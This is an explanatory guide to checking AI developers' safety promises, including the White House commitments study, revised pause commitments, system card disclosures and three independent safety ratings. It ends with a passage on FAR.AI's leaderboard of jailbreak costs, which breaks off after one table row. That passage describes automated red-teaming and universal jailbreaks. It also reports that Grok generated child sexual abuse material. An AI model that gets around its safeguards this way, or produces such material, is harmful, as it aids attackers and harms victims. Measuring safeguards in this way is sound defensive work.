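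The weak point of an accuracy claim is often the source of the test cases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims in advertising before they make them. In April 2025, it announced a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was built to classify academic writing. The company lacked evidence that the tool worked on the kinds of text its customers would give it. The settlement bars Workado from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

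The FTC's 2024 case against Evolv shows why both kinds of error matter. Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to schools, claiming they would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used in a stabbing. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. A vendor could have truthfully advertised few false alarms at the first setting or better detection at the second, but a school needs both at the same setting. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about the scanners' performance and let some schools cancel their contracts.

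Both companies settled, so no court has ruled on the FTC's allegations. The FTC sees only a small fraction of vendors' accuracy claims and usually acts after customers have paid. A buyer can partly check a claim before paying by asking for the test report and then trying the product on a few hundred of the buyer's own messages, along with some attacks the vendor hasn't seen.

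## Comparing AI developers' promises with what they disclose

People outside a frontier developer cannot directly test its promise to protect a model from theft, or to check the next model for dangerous abilities, the way a buyer can try a chatbot filter on real messages before paying for it. They can compare the promise with what the developer later publishes, but this is slow because many promises are vague and the evidence may be in any of dozens of documents.

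### Turning a promise into questions

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the companies had shown that they were keeping these commitments. With a few additions, its method works for almost any promise.

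1. Copy the exact words and the date, and read what they apply to. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. The September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Under either text, a developer could release a smaller model without testing it and break no promise.
2. Look at the verb. "We will publish" is a promise, and "we aim to" is not. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the goals in the company's safety roadmap are "not hard commitments but rather public goals".
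3. Split the promise into questions with a yes or no answer. One White House commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The commitment breaks down into three questions: does the company have security measures for weights in particular, does it have a programme for detecting insider threats, and does it limit access to the staff who need it?
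4. Decide what would count as a yes before searching, or almost anything will look good enough.
5. Search the company's own documents, including system cards, safety frameworks, security pages, the terms of its bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and archived copies of pages it has removed. An AI search tool can help to find pages, but someone still has to read them.
6. Give each question one of five answers: shown, no public evidence, broken, changed or not applicable.
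7. Ask a second person to answer the same questions separately.

Calling a promise broken requires evidence of the breach, such as a missed deadline or an admission by the company. A lack of public evidence that the company kept the promise does not show that it was broken.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI two yeses for protecting model weights because it had described secure research environments and a service called AccessManager that limits which staff can reach sensitive material, including weights. They gave it no point for an insider threat programme, having found no evidence of one. Next to that answer they cite an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but they didn't count press articles as evidence. OpenAI may well have had such a programme, or been building one, so the right answer is "no public evidence".

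Deciding in advance what counts also means readers don't have to rely on a company's assessment of itself. Salesforce said it had met the commitment on outside reports of flaws because it had a bug bounty, but it didn't specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing facts about its models as "information sharing", while Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that it shared more than anyone could read online.

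Some promises are too vague to score meaningfully. The companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and any large company has probably done something towards both. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

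### What 16 companies had shown by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which made 480 answers for the 16 companies. They counted only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. A company got a point on a question only if they found enough evidence.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

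Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps promote them. Far fewer disclosed information that is burdensome or awkward to share. The first commitment was to red-team models, which means deliberately attacking or misusing them to find their weaknesses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk listed in the commitment. They were also the only companies to get the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

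The commitment with the highest average score, 92%, was marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. That average is inflated because companies whose main models produced neither got full marks automatically. The lowest average was for securing model weights, but the published figures for it differ.

| Average score | Full-length version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
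| All commitments, in the summary | 52% | 54% |
| All commitments, in the results | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Weight security, in the summary | 17% | 17% |
| Weight security, in the results | 16.7% | 22.9% |

Palantir's score must account for the difference between 16.7% and 22.9%. Three questions for 16 companies make 48 possible points, so the two percentages equal 8 and 11 points. The chart in the full-length version shows Palantir with 0% on weight security, but the detailed score sheet at the back gives it all three points by default, because Wang and colleagues did not consider it a developer of frontier models. They evidently included those points in the conference version's results, but still wrote that eleven companies scored zero and that none got full marks. Neither statement can be true if Palantir has all three points.

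Palantir has no model weights to protect, so it can't be scored on how well it protects them. The other 15 companies scored 8 of 45 possible points, or 18%, and ten of them scored none. The 17% figure is therefore close enough, but 23% is best avoided. The overall average is higher in the conference version because of Palantir's three points and two more for sharing information with other companies.

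The full-length version also misstates the scores of two leading companies. Its text gives Anthropic and Microsoft the same score as OpenAI, 83.3%, but the scores calculated from its chart are 80% for Anthropic and 73.3% for Microsoft, the same as in the conference version.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single point, and another pair of careful readers could easily have reversed that. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, before the whole team settled the rest. That is about halfway between perfect agreement and the 50% expected if each had said yes to half the questions at random, though the researchers call it substantial agreement. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

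Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their study is that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. They also accept that security justifies some secrecy, and that a company may not be free to reveal what it shared with a government. But at least one company published something on each of the three questions about model weights, so the others could probably have done the same without making their weights easier to steal.

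The 53% is therefore the share of questions on which companies had published enough evidence. The other 47% lacked that evidence, which doesn't show that the companies broke their promises. The figure is also two years old, and the companies have replaced their main models since. In April 2026, for instance, Meta announced a safety report for its model Muse Spark in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). That report would be new evidence on several of the questions. Someone judging a company today should answer the 30 questions again rather than rely on the old scores.

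### When silence breaks a promise

If a company promised to publish something, its failure to publish it counts against it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

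Neither company had published a framework by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Both frameworks were then 16 months late. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had earlier listed twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and neither company was on the list.

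This promise scores as broken, which the companies could easily disprove by pointing to a dated document. Mistral defended itself against the index in general, telling Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that businesses decide how to deploy its open-weight models and can build in the controls they need. That is a serious argument about who should be responsible for controls, but Mistral had still committed to publishing a framework.

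Mistral and Z.ai may have controls despite the missing documents. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had no published framework either, but it hadn't signed in Seoul, so it didn't break this promise.

### Keeping a promise by changing it

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by replacing it with a weaker one. The clearest examples involve promises to pause, which are probably the most expensive for a frontier developer to keep.

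Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In October 2024, the company said a revised version kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

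Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now sets out the measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes two situations in which it would still delay a "highly capable" model, such as one that could double the pace of AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
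- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Yet this situation worries Anthropic. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. It wrote that this situation hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

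Critics didn't accept this. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some concluded that such commitments from any AI company are worthless. One Future of Life Institute reviewer judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company may do little good if others overtake it. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that situation arose.

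A pause promise counts as "broken" if the developer rewrote it after one of its models should already have triggered a pause, and as "changed" if the developer rewrote it before then. "Changed" is the fairer score for Anthropic, although the distinction may be little comfort to anyone who had relied on the promise. Anthropic published the new version with its reasons and a list of changes, and the critics' case above doesn't show that a model had already triggered the old promise.

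The same revision added promises that are easier to check. Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so outsiders can tell whether one is late. It also promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures.

Meta's change is easier to overlook. Meta wrote in its *Frontier AI Framework* that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk, "we will stop development". In 2026, Meta replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the matching sentence no longer includes those words. Meta instead promises to take the measures listed in a table, so readers have to check the table to learn what it would do.

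But another change in the same passage made the framework stricter. The threshold used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and is now whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which is easier for a model to meet. Meta introduced the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". That was true of this threshold, but a reader who relied on the description wouldn't have known to look for the missing words about stopping.

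A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute criticized both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, noting that OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its own. OpenAI gave a reason much like Anthropic's when it published the update in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce this publicly.

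Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Their reading is therefore worth checking against the frameworks, which are public.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute observes that these offers would take effect only if several leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that each could verify. None of the companies specified what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. Because no company can break such a promise by itself, it shouldn't count as a replacement for their earlier promises.

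Readers can find such changes by searching the old and new versions for words like "pause", "stop", "delay", "until" and "unless", then comparing the definitions, the deadlines and the people who decide. A company's own list of changes is useful, but companies tend to describe their changes favorably. In 2024, for example, Anthropic raised the maximum time between its full assessments of a model under development from three months to six, and called the revised policy "more flexible and nuanced". It did disclose the change and explain that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequency.

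It also helps to record which version of a policy a claim refers to. Anthropic released versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the three months after 3.0, and version 3.4, which still has an appendix on competitors, took effect on 8 July 2026. A claim that Anthropic "follows its Responsible Scaling Policy" could refer to any of them.

### Testing a sentence in a system card

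Developers use system cards to report whether they did the testing they promised. The cards are long, and readers tend to remember the reassuring sentences. Readers can assess these sentences by checking what the developer measured, on which version of the model, against what threshold, and who made the decision.

A weak disclosure about an invented model, Corvid 2, might read: "Extensive testing with outside experts showed that Corvid 2 does not meaningfully increase the risk of biological attacks." A strong one might read: "In March, an outside laboratory gave the release version of Corvid 2, with its refusal training removed, 80 problems in planning laboratory work. The model solved 22, and our framework requires stronger safeguards at 40. Our head of safety approved the release on 3 April over one reviewer's objection."

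| Question | Weak sentence | Strong sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer measure? | "Extensive testing", which could be a few conversations | Problems solved, 22 out of 80 |
| On which version? | Unknown | The release version, without its training to refuse |
| Against what threshold? | "Meaningfully", which the developer can define afterwards | 40 problems, from a published framework |
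| Who decided? | Unknown | The head of safety, over an objection |

Both sentences could be true, and the model could be equally safe in both cases, but the strong one gives critics specific details to examine. The margin of error on 22 out of 80 is about 10 percentage points, so the result is well below the threshold of 40 out of 80, or 50%. A biologist could object that the problems were too hard, and that a model might help an attacker a good deal without solving any of them. Anyone can check whether the framework already contained the threshold in March or the developer added it after seeing the result.

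Refusal training matters here because a model may fail a test simply by declining to answer. An attacker who gets around the refusals would then get more help than the test suggested. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test versions of their models that don't refuse, but found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the main model the institute assessed. In such a trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, which is the most direct way to measure how much the model helps. A developer that claims "no meaningful uplift" without a trial is inferring it from other tests.

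A clean test result means less if the test was small. If a model gives no harmful answers in 50 attempts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be nearly 6%, which would be high for a product with millions of users.

The date of testing matters as well as the version tested. The Future of Life Institute quotes OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that outsiders had tested the model before its public release, even though its own staff were already using it widely. If OpenAI had promised to test before any use, the tests were late. But no other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so this doesn't show that the others did better.

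Real thresholds are rarely as simple as 40 problems out of 80. One of Anthropic's is whether a model could make AI advance twice as fast as it did between 2018 and 2024. No test measures that speedup, so somebody has to weigh many kinds of evidence and decide. The company writes that it can't yet give very specific details in advance about which evaluations will settle the matter. A sentence in a card that a model "did not reach the threshold" would then report a judgement, and a reader should look for the evidence behind it and any sign of disagreement inside the company.

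Developers differ in how clearly they explain who makes that judgement. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on each risk report. If the company's argument depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too, its board and a separate trust must also approve the decision.

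Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also promises that an outside expert will review a risk report and publish comments on it, but only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. If a report appears without a review, the company may have broken its promise or decided that it didn't apply, and a reader would need to check the company's explanation before concluding either.

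## Using independent ratings of AI developers

Checking one developer's promises against everything it has published can take days. Several organisations outside the developers' control now do this checking and publish independent ratings, which are grades or scores for a company or its model. Most of the evidence for these ratings still comes from the developers, who write the system cards, safety frameworks and survey answers that the raters read.

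An independent rating mainly measures what a company has disclosed and how good it looks to the graders. A developer with strong controls will score badly if it publishes little, while one that describes controls it doesn't have may score well until someone discovers the description is false.

Three of these ratings cover most of the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (July 2026) grades nine companies on their overall safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores only the published frameworks of 12 developers. It was produced on behalf of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models, from training data to customers.

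### How to read a rating

| | AI Safety Index | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 37, in six domains | 65, in four areas | 100, in three areas |
| Evidence | Public documents, news, benchmark results and a company survey | Safety frameworks only | Public documents, plus reports that seven companies wrote for the index |
| Weights | Each reviewer's choice within a domain; domains count equally | Published; areas count equally | One point per indicator |
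| Raters | Seven outside experts | SaferAI researchers | The research team, with two scorers per indicator |
| Company's chance to reply | The survey, before grading | None described | A week to answer the draft scores, then discussion |
| Interests | The institute campaigns on AI risk | SaferAI helped to write one of the frameworks | One researcher later joined Google |

A rating's indicators define what "safe" or "transparent" means, and they may leave out the control you care about. For instance, the Future of Life Institute could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

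The weight given to each area of a rating can change how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues weighted four areas equally and gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. If they had counted the measures for reducing risk twice, Google DeepMind would have led by 22% to 21%.

Giving companies a chance to reply matters because raters miss evidence. Wan and colleagues sent each company its draft scores, and the average then rose by 9.7 points, to 41 out of 100, almost entirely because of the companies' replies. For six companies that had submitted no report, the team also had an AI agent repeat its search for evidence. On average, the agent found evidence the human team had overlooked on 13 of the 100 indicators. It also retrieved a lot of irrelevant material, so people had to check its findings. When a rating records "no public evidence" of a control, the raters may have missed evidence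 that is public.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven volunteer reviewers then read the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave every company one letter grade per domain and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them for each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

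| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
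| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers preparation for future systems that match or exceed human abilities and that people might fail to control. It was also the weakest domain in the previous edition, when every company's grade was in the D or F range, as Fortune (2025) reported.

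Some results are closer than the letter grades show. A B- starts at 2.7, and Anthropic missed it by 0.04. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer raising Anthropic's grade by a full letter in one domain would have added about 0.02 to its overall score. Two such changes would have given Anthropic a B- and made eWeek's headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), false. Fewer reviewers graded some domains, so each reviewer's grade counted for more there.

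Small changes between editions call for the same caution. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C after the December 2025 edition, but the boundary between those grades is 2.3, so its score may have fallen by only a few hundredths of a point. Its score is still higher than the 2.10 the Future of Life Institute gave it in the July 2025 edition. Anthropic's score barely changed over the same year, from 2.64 to 2.66. xAI's fall from 1.23 to 0.65 is much too large to dismiss.

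### Following one indicator to a grade

One of the six indicators in the risk assessment domain is whether outsiders tested a model for safety before its release. The Future of Life Institute asked reviewers to consider how independent the testers were, including whether they chose their own methods and could publish what they found. The reviewers saw a long evidence sheet, which comes down to roughly this:

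| Company | Outside testers | Control over publication | Tests finished before wide internal use? | Grade for the whole domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Testers may publish after company review | Not specified | C+ |
| OpenAI | Five organisations and some individual testers | Findings from before release need OpenAI's approval | No | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Three firms | Google DeepMind published its own summary | Not specified | C+ |
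| Meta | Eight firms | Not specified | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | D- |
| Z.ai | None, by its own survey answer | None to publish | No tests | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No public mention | No public mention | No public mention | F |

Each reviewer gave the whole domain one letter grade, based on all six indicators, rather than grading this one separately. The short scale that guided them allows for "limited external review" at a B, "little external input" at a C and "no external review" at a D.

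Meta used eight outside firms but got a D+. The reviewers may have doubted the firms' independence, since Meta did not describe its financial ties to them. They may also have marked Meta down on other indicators, such as its lack of tests for manipulation. Outsiders can't tell which, because the institute doesn't publish the individual grades or the weights behind them.

Two of the other five indicators can't explain any difference between the companies, because the human uplift trials were missing and the institute found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations.

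Z.ai admitted that it had commissioned no outside tests, while DeepSeek published nothing on the subject and did not answer the survey. Both got an F in this domain, so Z.ai's admission did not visibly improve its grade.

The evidence sheets sometimes contradict the institute's summary of them. The summary states that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, but the sheet also has an answer for Meta. The institute also praised Meta for bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but according to the sheet, Meta's AI bounty covers only privacy and security flaws. For checking a claim about a particular control, the company's entry in the sheet is a better source than its grade, and the entry usually cites a system card or a survey answer.

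### Testing the index

Two of the 37 indicators have little to do with a company's controls: whether it answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. That open letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could have excellent safeguards and still oppose a ban, though the institute argues that endorsement "publicly commits organizations and individuals to restraint". Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's signed, and his company got an F for existential safety.

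These two indicators probably had little effect on the ranking. Both are in the information sharing domain, which has ten indicators and makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score, and moving both from an F to an A would add 0.13 points. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, 0.01 points apart, are the only neighbouring companies separated by less than that. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the letter, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Without these indicators, the two companies might have swapped places, but the order of the top four would almost certainly be the same.

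The survey matters more as a source of evidence for the rest of the index. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, used it to supply details about how they protect whistleblowers. For the first time since the first edition, xAI did not return the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing answers may have contributed to the drop, but reviewers also gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that its chatbot Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale.

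The survey answers are self-reported. For example, the entry saying that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its safety framework is based on the company's own answer. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting reviewers choose the weights makes grading less consistent.

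The table of grades is a safer source to quote than the text, which has a few careless statements. The Future of Life Institute wrote that no company "exceeds C-" on existential safety, when the highest grade in its table is a D+. The statement is literally true, but most readers would think that a company had got a C-. The same sentence appears next to the table in the institute's two-page summary. Elsewhere, the full text gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+, although OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C by the institute's own boundaries.

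The institute defends the index mainly by arguing that competition can reward companies for putting profit before safety, and that comparable public grades put pressure on them to do better. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could follow changes. It also briefed reviewers on Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments and often follow government standards instead. The best defence of the index is probably its appendix, which contains the evidence the reviewers used, so anyone who distrusts them can grade the companies again.

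The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that Elon Musk supported the institute early on, but his company xAI got an F, so this connection is less worrying than it might look. The institute's campaigning for stricter regulation is a better reason for caution, because it gives the institute a reason to highlight low grades. The institute chose the indicators and the reviewers, but the reviewers decided the grades.

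Companies have said little in response to the index. After the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance", and xAI sent what seemed to be an automatic reply: "Legacy media lies". In these replies, neither company identified an error in the index. Six other companies did not immediately respond.

### Scoring the safety frameworks alone

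Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the frameworks commit companies to do. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

They gave each of the twelve frameworks a score on every criterion, 780 scores in all. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it partly addresses it, and 75% if it covers it in substantial detail. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns less than a commitment such as "we will". They published the relevant quotations and their reasons for each score, so readers can check the judgements.

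| Developer | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| NVIDIA, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median developer scored 18%. These scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal that older industries took decades to approach. A fairer comparison is with what AI developers have already managed. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into one hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. A typical developer could therefore triple its score by copying commitments its competitors have already made.

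The largest gap was in governance, where the imaginary framework scored 75% and the median company 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. No framework scored above 10% on finding previously unknown kinds of risk, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but vague commitments, such as a promise to act "as appropriate", are hard to violate.

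But scoring a document can't show whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report them. Another company may have better controls than its framework describes. The scores also give credit for having a process, even a bad one. A developer could earn full marks for setting a danger threshold far too high or hiring an auditor who knows too little to find anything.

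G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The score may still be fair, since people who know what a good framework contains can help a company write one. But a high score shows how well the text matches the raters' criteria and is little evidence of how G42 behaves.

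The scores are also out of date for at least Anthropic, because they cover version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company withdrew its promise to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so those are a better guide to current frameworks.

### Scoring what companies disclose

Wan and colleagues use 100 indicators to check whether a company has published particular facts, such as how much computing power it used, which risks it tested for, or how many customers it has. They don't try to grade safety. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

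For someone checking claims about controls, a few of the indicators are more useful than the total:

- Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.
- Eight listed the measures they had built into their models to reduce risk. Only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well such measures work.
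- Eight disclosed how they protect model weights from theft.

The last result looks much better than the one in the White House commitments study, where most companies had shown no evidence of weight security by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to their own index, because it led some companies to make new disclosures. These disclosures help outsiders, but they aren't evidence that security improved, since the companies may have had the same security all along and described it only when they could earn a point for doing so.

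The average scores don't show how much of the fall from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025 came from companies disclosing less and how much came from harder questions. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, changed another 36 and kept only nine. They also made some indicators stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for describing several of its model's abilities in general terms, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

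For the transparency index, two people scored each company on each indicator, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores before discussing the rest. The AI Safety Index provides no such figure because its reviewers' grades are confidential. However, Wan and colleagues give the average transparency score for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as 30 in one place and 25.3 in another. The second figure must be wrong because none of the three scored below 26.

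### What agreement between ratings is worth

Five developers appear in all three ratings. Ranked only against each other, they come out like this:

| Developer | AI Safety Index | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Google DeepMind (Google) | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |
| Meta | 4th | 3rd | 4th |
| xAI | 5th | 5th | 5th |

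The AI Safety Index's ranking of the five companies differs from each of the other rankings only in the order of two adjacent companies. Two random rankings of five companies would match at least this closely only one time in 24, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

The absolute scores can't be compared, though. Anthropic's safety framework got a B- from the institute's reviewers but only 34% from Stelling and colleagues. The two sets of raters read different versions of the policy, but their different standards probably explain most of the gap.

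The ratings disagree partly because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues score Meta's framework less than one percentage point above Google DeepMind's. They credit Meta with more explicit descriptions of how harm might occur and more detailed plans for monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also counts published research, benchmark results and governance, where Google DeepMind does better.

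Google passes OpenAI in the transparency index because OpenAI discloses almost nothing about how it builds its models. But OpenAI scores higher on the parts closest to safety. It earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% for disclosing safeguards built into the model, against 20% and 40% for Google. On those two topics alone, OpenAI and Anthropic tie, followed by Google, Meta and xAI in the same order as in the AI Safety Index.

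DeepSeek is the most striking case, ranking fourth for transparency but seventh in the AI Safety Index among the eight companies in both indexes. It publishes a lot about its model's design and training but scored zero on monitoring the model after release. A buyer who treated its transparency score as a measure of safety would overestimate its safety.

The raters read many of the same documents, so their three similar rankings should not be counted as three separate confirmations. Suppose a developer's system card claims that an outside laboratory tested the final model, when the laboratory tested only an early version. Relying on that false claim, the institute's reviewers could credit the developer for outside testing, and Wan and colleagues could give it a point for disclosing who did the tests.

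The overlap is even greater for safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI had collected, but had its own reviewers do the grading. When the institute and SaferAI both rank Anthropic's framework first, they are giving two opinions on largely the same material. Their agreement is some evidence that the framework is more detailed than the others, since different people reached the same view, but it adds no evidence about whether Anthropic follows it.

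Independent confirmation has to come from evidence that the developer didn't write. The AI Safety Index includes a little of this evidence. Four of its 37 indicators are safety benchmark results, and it also draws on news reports and court cases. These sources could contradict a system card, whereas another rating based on the same system card would probably repeat its mistakes.

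## Checking claims against tests and incidents

Outside testers can break a safeguard and so refute the developer's claim that it works, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the safeguard will always work. If testers also record the resources an attack required, readers learn how hard the safeguard is to beat, which is often more useful than knowing whether it can be beaten.

### The price of getting past a safeguard

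In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, published a leaderboard that measures how much effort an attacker needs. FAR.AI attacked four leading models under the same conditions, using an automated toolkit and several hundred thousand prompts that asked for help with dangerous projects such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It also estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

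| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 if one exists |
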